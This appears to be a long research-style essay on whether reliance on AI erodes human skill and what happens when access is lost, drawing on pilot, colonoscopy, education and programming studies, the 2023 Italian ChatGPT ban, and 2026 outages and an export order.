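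The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally report the failures. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what. Twelve followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned height, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading was false, fifteen of the sixteen slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

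Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so their experiment shows which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost. They describe an older study that did measure loss. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Flight regulations reflect the same difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but has to stop flying by instruments after six months of inactivity.

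Office work depends much more on remembering procedures and spotting oddities than on hand-eye skill, so a billing clerk's abilities probably fade more like a pilot's navigation skills than like a pilot's steering skills. Some of the loss may be avoidable. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because people who follow the computer's work closely keep their skills, but it may also be because inattentive pilots navigate worse whether or not they have spent years using automation.

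### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI itself erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used the AI only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its arrival and the three months after.

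Before AI was introduced, nineteen doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That would be a very fast loss. The doctors had been in medicine for almost 28 years on average, and each performed only about 39 examinations with AI during the study period, not counting a short familiarisation period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like but had got into the habit of paying less attention, which they might be able to drop within weeks.

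The clinics' patients and workload had also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists and carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's review of the study, Zhou (2025) considers this a serious gap because doctors find less when they hurry.

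One result from the study points away from deskilling. On days when the AI was switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. If nothing else had changed, a helpful tool should have raised the rate. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or everyone may have been more rushed. The difference is also small enough to be chance, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

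Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a better-designed trial from Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

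| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors had performed about 180 examinations each with AI, several times as many as the Polish doctors, so they had more opportunity to lose their skill. The trial could still have missed a modest decline. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than twenty examinations in the last phase, and for the experienced doctors the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, though not a relative fall as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial used a different AI system and counted polyps rather than adenomas, which may explain some of the difference between the results.

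*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is fair, though the Norwegian trial deserves more weight. Neither study lasted long enough to show the effects of ten years of AI use. In both, the AI highlighted areas on a screen while doctors still performed every examination themselves, whereas the hospital's billing system took over the job.

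### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The pilots and most of the doctors had mastered their work before a machine took over part of it. Someone who learns with AI from the start may never develop the skill. After a failure, a person who once knew a job can usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it. Experienced people may also notice that they are getting rusty, which gives their profession some warning, but a beginner has no earlier performance to compare with.

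Bastani and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, they divided about fifty maths classes into three groups for four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, and the third with GPT Tutor. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

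*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students did 48% better on practice problems with one kind of AI, GPT Base, and 127% better with another, GPT Tutor. When the students then took an exam without any help, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, because many had used it to get answers. GPT Tutor avoided most of this harm.

The tutor's success is encouraging, since the same underlying model harmed learning in one version and did little damage in the other. But although students did 127% better in practice with the tutor, they showed nothing close to that gain when they worked alone. A school or employer that judged either tool by the quality of assisted work would have badly overestimated how much people were learning.

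In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used an AI assistant to learn an unfamiliar code library understood it less well afterwards than those who worked without one, and on average did not finish significantly faster. Some of the programmers with AI, mainly those who asked it for explanations, learned nearly as well as those without it. Those who repeatedly asked it to debug their code scored lowest, below even those who had it write the code for them.

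AI can also improve training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed colonoscopies on their own better than doctors who trained conventionally. The study had only six doctors, so the evidence is weak, but the result is plausible. An AI that points at a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, and the trainee still has to steer the camera and remove the polyp. By contrast, a student who copies out a finished solution practises hardly any of the skill that the exam tests.

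Losing one narrow skill to a machine may not matter much, as with long division and calculators. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are different because people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement all at once. These abilities support one another, and people also need them to check whether the AI is right. The Turkish students lost some ground in one school subject over four sessions, which doesn't show a general decline in reasoning. Anyone worried about a general decline would need to measure whether losing practice to AI in one kind of work also makes people worse at others.

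### Who trains the next experts

A profession can die out even while all its experts keep their skills, if nobody learns from them. Young people at firms have traditionally done routine work and learned the harder parts of the job from their supervisors, but AI now does much of that routine work.

Ide (2026) built an economic model of this arrangement in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. Everyone in the model lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines cannot do, and each novice leaves the job with the same skill as the expert who supervised them. The best experts therefore matter both for what they produce and for passing their methods on to several people at once.

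In Ide's model, skills can be lost even if every novice still has a job. Suppose a trade has ten leading experts with a skill of 100, ten ordinary experts with a skill of 60, and a hundred novices. Each leading expert needs ten novices, so the leading experts employ all hundred, and the whole next generation has a skill of 100. The ordinary experts have nobody to do their routine work, so they produce nothing.

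Then a machine takes over half of the routine tasks. The leading experts now need only fifty novices, so the other fifty go to work for the ordinary experts, who can start producing too. Output rises at once because twenty experts are working instead of ten. But half of the next generation has learned from ordinary experts, whose skill is 60, so the average skill of that generation falls to 80.

In this small example, the trade could recover a generation later, as the fifty novices who trained with the leading experts took on novices of their own. But Ide's model has a long tail of ever better experts, so some better practice always has yet to reach everyone. If better practices spread more slowly, growth is permanently lower.

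The novices who lost their places with the best experts would have paid to keep them, since the training is worth a great deal later. But they have no money, and they cannot borrow against their future skills because a lender could not seize those skills if they failed to repay. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. This is why, according to Ide, a competitive market would not fix the problem by itself.

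In the same model, AI can instead speed up growth. If it saves experts enough supervision time, each one can take on more projects and may end up with at least as many novices as before. New kinds of work that need novices have a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on who now learns from whom. The support so far is mostly press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

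There is more evidence on how many young people get jobs. Ide cites five studies, published between 2024 and 2026, in which junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI did worse than other workers. These studies compare groups, so anything else that hit the same occupations at the same time, such as a slump in technology hiring, could explain part of the gap. In the Census Bureau survey described earlier, nearly all employers said AI had not changed their total employment. This doesn't rule out a fall in junior hiring, because a firm that replaced two departing juniors with an experienced engineer and a salesperson would also report no change.

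Neither kind of evidence measures training. A firm could hire fewer juniors but teach each of them better, or hire as many as before but have them only check AI output. To find out whether a profession is still producing skilled workers to replace those who leave, researchers would have to follow young workers for several years and test what they can do without help.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe another way a society could lose knowledge. In their model, as Ide summarises it, AI agents replace people's own efforts to learn, and this erodes the stock of shared knowledge. A billing clerk who works out why an insurer keeps refusing a certain claim solves her own problem, but she may also tell a colleague or post the answer in a forum. If an AI agent gets the claim through for her, she never learns the reason and can't pass it on. Each clerk who uses an agent reasonably saves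 an afternoon, but the forum stops getting new answers and is useless after the rules have changed a few times.

This result is theoretical and leaves open how much of the lost knowledge would survive elsewhere. An AI company might collect the same lesson from thousands of hospitals and put it into its next model. Hospitals might then handle refused claims better than ever, but they would lose that knowledge if they lost the AI, so they would be no better able to work without it.

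### An equation for forgetting

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to turn results like these into a single equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people delegate to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, which is faster if people already have some skill (H), have more left to learn (1 − H) and do more of the work themselves (1 − D). The overall speed of learning is set by α, while ε, usually 0.01, represents what people could learn from scratch, for instance from books. The second part is forgetting, at a speed set by β.

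If people delegate everything, D is 1 and the learning part disappears. Skill then halves every ln 2/β. Park and colleagues estimated β from four published findings, which gives the following half-lives:

| Skill | Reported decline | Time exposed | Half-life under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths exam performance | 17% | 4 sessions | About 15 sessions |
| Finding adenomas | 21% | 12 weeks | About 35 weeks |
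| Spatial memory of GPS users | 30% | 36 months | About 6 years |
| Airline pilots' skills | 38% | 240 months | About 29 years |

Each of these four half-lives comes from a single measurement, and all four measurements have problems, so the range is not reliable. Reliable figures would be very useful for planning, because an industry whose workers forget half their skill in 35 weeks needs a completely different plan from one whose workers take 29 years.

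The pilots' 38% appears to be the six out of sixteen in Casner's experiment who failed to fly one heading. Park and colleagues assume that practically all the pilots could once have done it, and they treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. The estimated half-life depends heavily on which error one picks. It would be 24 years based on the seven pilots who misjudged the point for abandoning the landing, and 215 years based on the one who had trouble tuning a navigation radio.

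The 35-week half-life for colonoscopy comes from the Polish study, whose results are uncertain, and no comparable decline appeared in Norway. Even if the Polish decline was real, the half-life under full delegation should be nearer 18 weeks, because the doctors used AI in only about half of the later examinations. The calculation also ignores the practice they got from the other half. The paper sets α to 1 for these fits. With that value, and with time measured in weeks, the full equation implies that the doctors' skill would settle only about 4% below its starting point, so it cannot reproduce the 21% decline from which Park and colleagues calculated β.

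The figure for GPS users comes from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which cannot be converted into a percentage of lost skill. The Turkish students failed to learn the maths rather than forgetting it, so their results provide evidence about the learning part of the equation but very little about β.

Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that human skill collapses suddenly once AI reaches about 85% of human ability. They added a second equation, in which people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too, and simulated 100 people for 200 time steps. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when AI was at 80% of human ability or below, but ended at 0.16 when AI was at 90%.

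Nobody has observed such a threshold outside the simulation, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. It may partly result from the simulated people's starting skill of about 0.8, since they have a reason to delegate once AI is better than that. Tests of the threshold varied five other settings but not this one. The paper also measures AI's ability by its scores on four exams and benchmarks, on which GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023. Exam scores are a poor measure of how much of a job people can hand over to AI. Three and a half years after GPT-4 passed the threshold, a far stronger model still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

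The paper's broadest test uses maths scores from the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, with the share of people using the internet as a proxy for delegation. The equation has only three parameters and closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries (R² = 0.946). A simple curve of steady decline, with a separate starting level for each country, fits slightly better but needs sixteen parameters. The equation's simplicity counts in its favour, but internet use is a bad measure of how much maths pupils hand over to machines. The scores run from 2003 to 2022, so they end before pupils had ChatGPT. More than half of the average decline came between 2018 and 2022, when schools had closed for the pandemic.

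### Can people get the skill back?

Park and colleagues' equation does not support their further claim that the loss is practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it.

Suppose that skill has fallen to zero and the AI then disappears, so that D is 0. The time needed to reach a skill of H is:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

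With ε at 0.01, people regain half of full skill after about 4.6/α and 90% of it after about 6.7/α. Park and colleagues give a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α. That would be right only if people kept learning as slowly as they did on the first day. But in the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, because each thing people relearn helps them learn the next.

In the simulations α is 0.05, so the first half of the skill would return after about 92 steps, less than half the length of one simulation. The paper's supplement gives a figure of about 2,000 steps, but a passage in the main text on how sensitive recovery is to ε gives 77.8, which is much closer to the correct answer.

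The length of this in years depends on α, which nobody has measured. The value fitted to the school scores is 0.013, apparently per year, and at that rate even the corrected formula gives about 350 years. But children go from no maths to the level of the PISA tests in about ten years of school. The 0.013 evidently describes how slowly a country's average score drifts, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly people learn when they have teachers.

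The paper is more convincing on the direction of several effects. In its simulations, people keep more skill if the AI is sometimes unavailable, because every outage makes them practise. With AI at 90% of human ability, losing it a quarter of the time raises average skill from 0.13 to 0.35. Regular mandatory practice also helps people keep their skill. There is little reason to trust the exact numbers, but the general point agrees with Bainbridge, who expected operators of the most reliable systems to be the worst prepared.

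When a skill fades slowly, a profession may lose more of it to retirement than to forgetting. If a profession had the same even spread of ages as the billing clerks in the earlier example and stopped recruiting, half its members would have retired after twenty years. Pilots would take 29 years to forget half of what they know, if that estimate is right. Keeping experienced people in practice would then solve the smaller part of the problem, and the profession would also have to keep recruiting beginners it did not strictly need.

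### Rebuilding a profession from 10,000 experts

Suppose a country needs a million people to do some job without AI and has only 10,000 who still know how. Each of them trains two novices a year, and each novice can start teaching the next year. The number of experts triples every year, so it reaches 810,000 after four years and passes a million in the fifth.

Five years is a long emergency, but it is nowhere near centuries. Different assumptions change the answer by very different amounts:

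| Assumption | When the total passes one million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 experts, two novices each, one year of training | Fifth year |
| Each expert can train only one novice a year | Seventh year |
| Only 100 experts remain | Ninth year |
| Training takes five years instead of one | Twenty-fifth year |

Losing 99% of the remaining experts adds only four years to the rebuilding time, because their number grows so quickly, but lengthening the training from one year to five adds twenty. So a country could probably rebuild its billing offices from a handful of old clerks, while replacing its surgeons or power-grid engineers would take a generation even with thousands of experts left to teach. The calculation doesn't apply if no experts are left, because the first few people would have to learn from manuals and mistakes before the number of experts could start tripling.

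The example is optimistic in other ways. In the fifth year, the country would have to find 1.62 million people to train and take them away from whatever else they were doing during the crisis. The experts would also be the only people able to do the work, so hospitals and power stations would go without them while they taught. The teaching would also get worse, because at the start of the fifth year two-thirds of the teachers would have only just finished their own training. In Ide's model, novices end up exactly as good as the person who trained them, which is a generous assumption when the teacher has one year's experience.

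Former experts could shorten the wait considerably, because someone who did the job ten years ago doesn't start from zero. Park and colleagues raise ε to 0.25 for a person who has kept some trace of the skill, which cuts the recovery time in their model by almost two-thirds, from 77.8 steps to 28. If the country still had 200,000 retired or retrained workers who could return after a few months of practice, it would have a fifth of the workforce it needed within the first year, and far more teachers. The hospital's forty former clerks are very valuable for the same reason, as long as the hospital can find them and they are willing to return.

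With 10,000 experts and no former workers, the country would have 30,000 trained people at the end of the first year, or 3% of what it needed. Whether it could wait for the rest would depend on the work. Hospitals short of billing clerks could get by for a while on estimated payments, but if the country were short of water treatment workers, the government would have to decide in the first week which cities to send the few it had.

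## What has happened when people lost access to AI

People who used AI every day have lost it for an afternoon or several weeks because of a technical fault, a government order or an experiment they had agreed to join. What we can learn about dependence from each loss varies with how long it lasted and what people could use instead. No country has yet had to rebuild a profession because its AI stopped working.

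### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI shut out users in the country until 28 April. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, but some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, tested whether Italy's ban on ChatGPT reduced programmers' output. They compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. On an average day, about 23% of these users did something productive, such as submitting or reviewing code. The ban had no significant effect on this share in Italy, and the estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 4% unlikely.

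Italian programmers did close fewer issues (reported bugs or requested improvements). On an average day 1.4% of users closed an issue, and the ban lowered this by 0.45 percentage points, or about a third.

Less experienced programmers, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The gain in activity then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

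During the ban, Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard as other alternatives. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after the ban, although many employers forbid using them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and found a clear drop in developers' output. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They counted each developer's weekly contributions, meaning new projects, saved changes and changes proposed to other people's projects. Losing ChatGPT reduced this total by 6.4%. The average Italian developer made about six contributions a week, so this meant one fewer every two or three weeks.

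Bonabi and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the different lengths of the two studies. Software development goes through rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback, and four days is too short to see the effect on a whole round. In the first week, programmers could also still finish work that ChatGPT had helped them start.

The two studies also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person was active on a given day, so a programmer who made five changes instead of six would count as unaffected. This probably explains only a small part of the difference in results, because they got similar results when they counted actions. Their finding that Italians closed fewer issues fits the longer study quite well, because it suggests people kept working but finished less.

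The studies disagree more seriously about beginners. According to Bonabi and colleagues, less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. A brief improvement followed by a longer decline would fit both studies, but nobody has shown that this happened. The longer study also has a weakness, because the ban covered Easter and Italy's Liberation Day. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but if Italians took more extra days off around these holidays than people in France and Portugal did, that may explain some of the loss.

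Developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. This is compatible with the evidence that AI can get in the way of learning, because using a language with ChatGPT's help is different from knowing it, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar code library showed.

The 6.4% is a fair estimate of the loss over four weeks from removing the ChatGPT of early 2023, when users had partial substitutes, but it is a poor guide to the loss of today's tools. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete tools like the Copilot of 2023 raised the number of commits by 40%, compared with 180% for the full set of tools. A developer who went back to the old pace would make 29% fewer commits after losing autocomplete and 64% fewer after losing the full set. Losing the full set would reduce releases of finished software by only about 23%. These figures assume that the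 developer can still work at the old pace, which becomes less certain with every year of using agents.

### Programmers who avoid working without AI

By late 2025, it had become difficult to pay programmers to work without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to repeat an experiment. In the first experiment, in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second began in August with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group.

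The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Each task without AI was a small loss of access that lasted until the task ended. The developers, who had a median of ten years' experience, then had to rely on their own considerable skills.

METR (2026) ran an experiment in which developers submitted tasks and had to do some of them without AI. METR reports that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to join the experiment, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. A third compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

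The missing tasks made the measurement unreliable. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks that would gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

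Lower pay could also explain the reluctance, because METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. The developer who expected to need 18 extra hours without AI would have earned $2,700 for them at the old rate, but only $900 at the new one. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut contributed. It lowered the pay while the tools were improving, so METR cannot separate the two effects. The developers it quotes explained their reluctance in terms of tedium and wasted time rather than money, which supports METR's view.

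The developers were unwilling to work without AI, but there is little sign that they were unable to. A programmer who expects a task to take 20 hours still expects to finish it. But a short enough deadline can make programmers dependent on AI. If a bug is going to shut down a hospital's computers tonight, a programmer who needs 20 hours to fix it will be too late to prevent the shutdown.

### Four days without a language model

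*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which frequent users of language models in South Korea were asked to stop using them for four working days in a row. The ten people in the final analysis were six university students, a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a language model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

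The participants could still use a search engine, ask another person or do the work themselves. They found it tiring to come up with search terms. Asking people felt like an imposition, and one student was afraid of being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. Two participants who did ask found people more helpful than the AI had been.

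Participants often underestimated how long their work would take. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Some people put tasks off until the study ended, and others abandoned them. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, sent them with mistakes. A study that counted only finished tasks would miss this loss of quality, since she still sent the emails.

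The break also had benefits. Participants felt they understood their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and they were prouder of the results. With less time for everything, they had to decide which tasks mattered. But they did not always want to recover a skill. The same graduate student concluded that, as a researcher rather than a developer, she didn't need to put effort into learning to code.

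Two participants described something closer to being unable to do the work. An undergraduate had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and did not think she could. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. Both may be right, but Oh and colleagues did not test anyone's skills. They interpret the disruption mostly as a sign that people had organised their work around instant help. This explains the delays well, but not the case of a student who never learned the skill.

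The undergraduate also said she would have stayed out of the study if she'd been given a coding assignment that week. METR had the same problem with its programmers. Researchers can usually take AI away only from people who consent, and people who expect to cope badly are less likely to consent. These experiments therefore probably understate the loss.

On the other hand, everyone around the ten participants still had AI, which may have made the four days harder. They had to keep up with classmates and colleagues who could work faster. If everyone lost AI at once, professors and employers would probably extend some deadlines.

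### ChatGPT, Claude and Grok fail together

People came closer to a general loss of AI on 3 September 2026, when three of the most widely used AI services broke down within hours of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. The failures came during working hours, in the morning in New York and the afternoon in Europe.

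The companies' status pages record when each failure began and ended. Pulsetic preserved Anthropic's log in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and OpenAI's in *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) and *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compare the incident records of all three companies.

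| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 hours 37 minutes |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 hours 12 minutes |

Ticong calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. The overlap was 78 minutes if OpenAI's failure began at 14:58, the time of the first notice in Pulsetic's copy of its log. No company has linked the failures.

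The loss of access was also only partial. Five of the seven models Anthropic listed as affected had recovered by 15:25. People who lost Claude at 13:26 could use ChatGPT for more than an hour before it failed too. Google's Gemini had a shorter disruption, from about 14:45 to 15:15, according to user complaints and outside monitoring, but Google never confirmed an incident. People running open-weight models on their own computers were unaffected.

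A person can open a different chatbot in a few seconds, but a company's software often cannot switch so easily. Ticong points out that an application built for one supplier's models switches to another's automatically only if engineers have set this up in advance. Tauschek also warns that an AI agent that fails partway through a long job can lose many minutes of work and leave changes half made.

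Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the outage cost. The University of Iowa's computing department, ITS, told staff and students that it had not seen any direct impact on campus users. In *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor feigned surprise that the world had not stopped, but noted that programmers have to write their own code again when Claude is down.

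By contrast, a run of more ordinary technology failures that autumn, including one at Microsoft, cost the United States more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). If the losses on 3 September had been that large, someone would probably have published an estimate, though the lack of one does not mean that the cost was zero.

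One would expect a failure this short to do little harm. Someone who sat idle for three hours would lose 7.5% of a forty-hour week, and most people could do something else and catch up later. Regular users also have some practice at coping with outages. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives totals, calculated from the companies' own figures, of about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and about 13 for Claude in the previous 90 days.

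### What investors do during an outage

Stock markets provide the best measurements of a short outage's effects, because they record every trade. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, compared trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. Prices also moved less, as they would if fewer well-informed people were trading.

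*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) measured the effect of ChatGPT outages on individual investors in five-minute intervals. During outages, their trading volume was 5.6% lower and they made 6.3% fewer trades. They could still have traded, since their brokers were working and they could read the news themselves. Some probably made the same trade when ChatGPT came back, a few hours later at most. This small fall in trading is good evidence that some investors rely on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that they can no longer interpret a company's results themselves.

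Larger figures for the effect of outages deserve suspicion. The claim of a 90% drop in Silicon Valley productivity, which circulated after Claude failed on 24 February 2026, was a joke by Yuchen Jin, a start-up founder, according to NDTV. Jin also said that he had not written a line of code in two months, which may be more informative. If an outage lasted long enough that he had to write code himself, it would also test whether two months without practice had made him slower.

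### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government caused a much longer loss on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers and restored them on 1 July, nineteen days later.

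This was more than a hundred times as long as the September outage, but it is weaker evidence about dependence. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, so customers had had them for only three days, which is too short a time to close a billing office or lose the skills of a trade. Customers could go back to the models they had been using the week before, and competitors' models were still on sale. The interrupted test of Fable 5 on freelance projects is typical of the harm one would expect, since the evaluators couldn't finish the experiment but could still do their jobs.

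The order is much better evidence about vulnerability. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but this time American customers lost the models too. Even a customer who had paid every bill and followed every rule would have lost access on the same day as everyone else. A second supplier would have solved the problem in this case, because the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models.

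The same order would be a far more serious test if the model had been in use for five years. By then, a hospital might have rebuilt its billing around the model and lost touch with its former clerks. Nineteen days without billing would still leave the hospital in the earlier example with more than a month of cash. But if the order lasted three months and no other model could do the work, the hospital would run out of money before it had trained new clerks.

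### Unwilling or unable

Most of the people in these cases had learned their work before they had AI. The Italian programmers had worked without ChatGPT until a few months before the ban, and most of METR's developers had been programming for years before coding agents existed. There is no sign that their employers had dismissed the people who could do the work by hand. Losing access delayed work, lowered output and left people strongly preferring to wait until the AI came back. In the formula for removal loss, A fell while L, the amount of human labour and skill, stayed roughly the same.

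According to the argument about dependence, the loss would be much larger if L had fallen too, after years in which people had neither practised the work nor trained successors. None of these cases tests that prediction. The mild effects of a three-hour outage don't show that a long one would be harmless, and a programmer's dislike of working without AI doesn't show that the skill has gone.

The losses were short for good reasons. Companies repair their services within hours because they lose customers while a service is down, and both governments restored access within a month. If this continues, a long loss after years of use may never happen. But as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants, operators get the least practice at handling failures when a system hardly ever fails. Prompt repairs therefore make a long failure less likely, but probably more harmful if it does happen.

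Researchers would not need to wait for a disaster to test whether people are unable to work without AI or only reluctant to. METR is considering experiments in which it would pay developers more and give each of them a fixed task, so that nobody could hold back the hard ones. Such an experiment could compare programmers who learned before coding agents existed with those who have always had them. If the second group left far more tasks unfinished without AI, even though everyone had plenty of time and good pay, reluctance probably would not explain the difference.

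## Why many AI systems could fail at once

Copies of an AI model are much less independent of one another than human workers are. When a billing clerk falls ill, a colleague takes over, because one clerk's illness rarely affects the rest. A flaw in a model's trained file affects every copy, and the copies often share a supplier, a data centre and a power source too. A common-cause failure happens when several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. If one hospital's billing AI breaks down, neighbouring hospitals may be able to process its claims, unless their own systems have failed at the same time.

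Suppose a hospital can send its billing to any of three AI suppliers, each of which is down 1% of the time, or about three and a half days a year. If they fail independently, all three are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year. But if all three also depend on one network service that is down 0.1% of the time, that service stops them all for nearly nine hours a year, even though it is down only a tenth as often as each supplier. Adding a fourth supplier that relies on the same service but otherwise fails independently would cut the 32 seconds to about a third of a second, but would not reduce the nine hours.

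Real services are somewhat more reliable than the suppliers in this example. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%. If they failed independently, both would be down at once for about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September 2026, 78 minutes passed between OpenAI's first notice and Claude's recovery. If failures were independent, an overlap that long would happen about once in seven years.

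Services can also fail at the same time without sharing any component. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) examined the official records of eight AI services up to August 2024 and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures clustered on weekdays and in American working hours. If every failure fell within a forty-hour working week, an overlap like September's would happen by chance about every twenty months, so it is weak evidence that the services share a hidden component.

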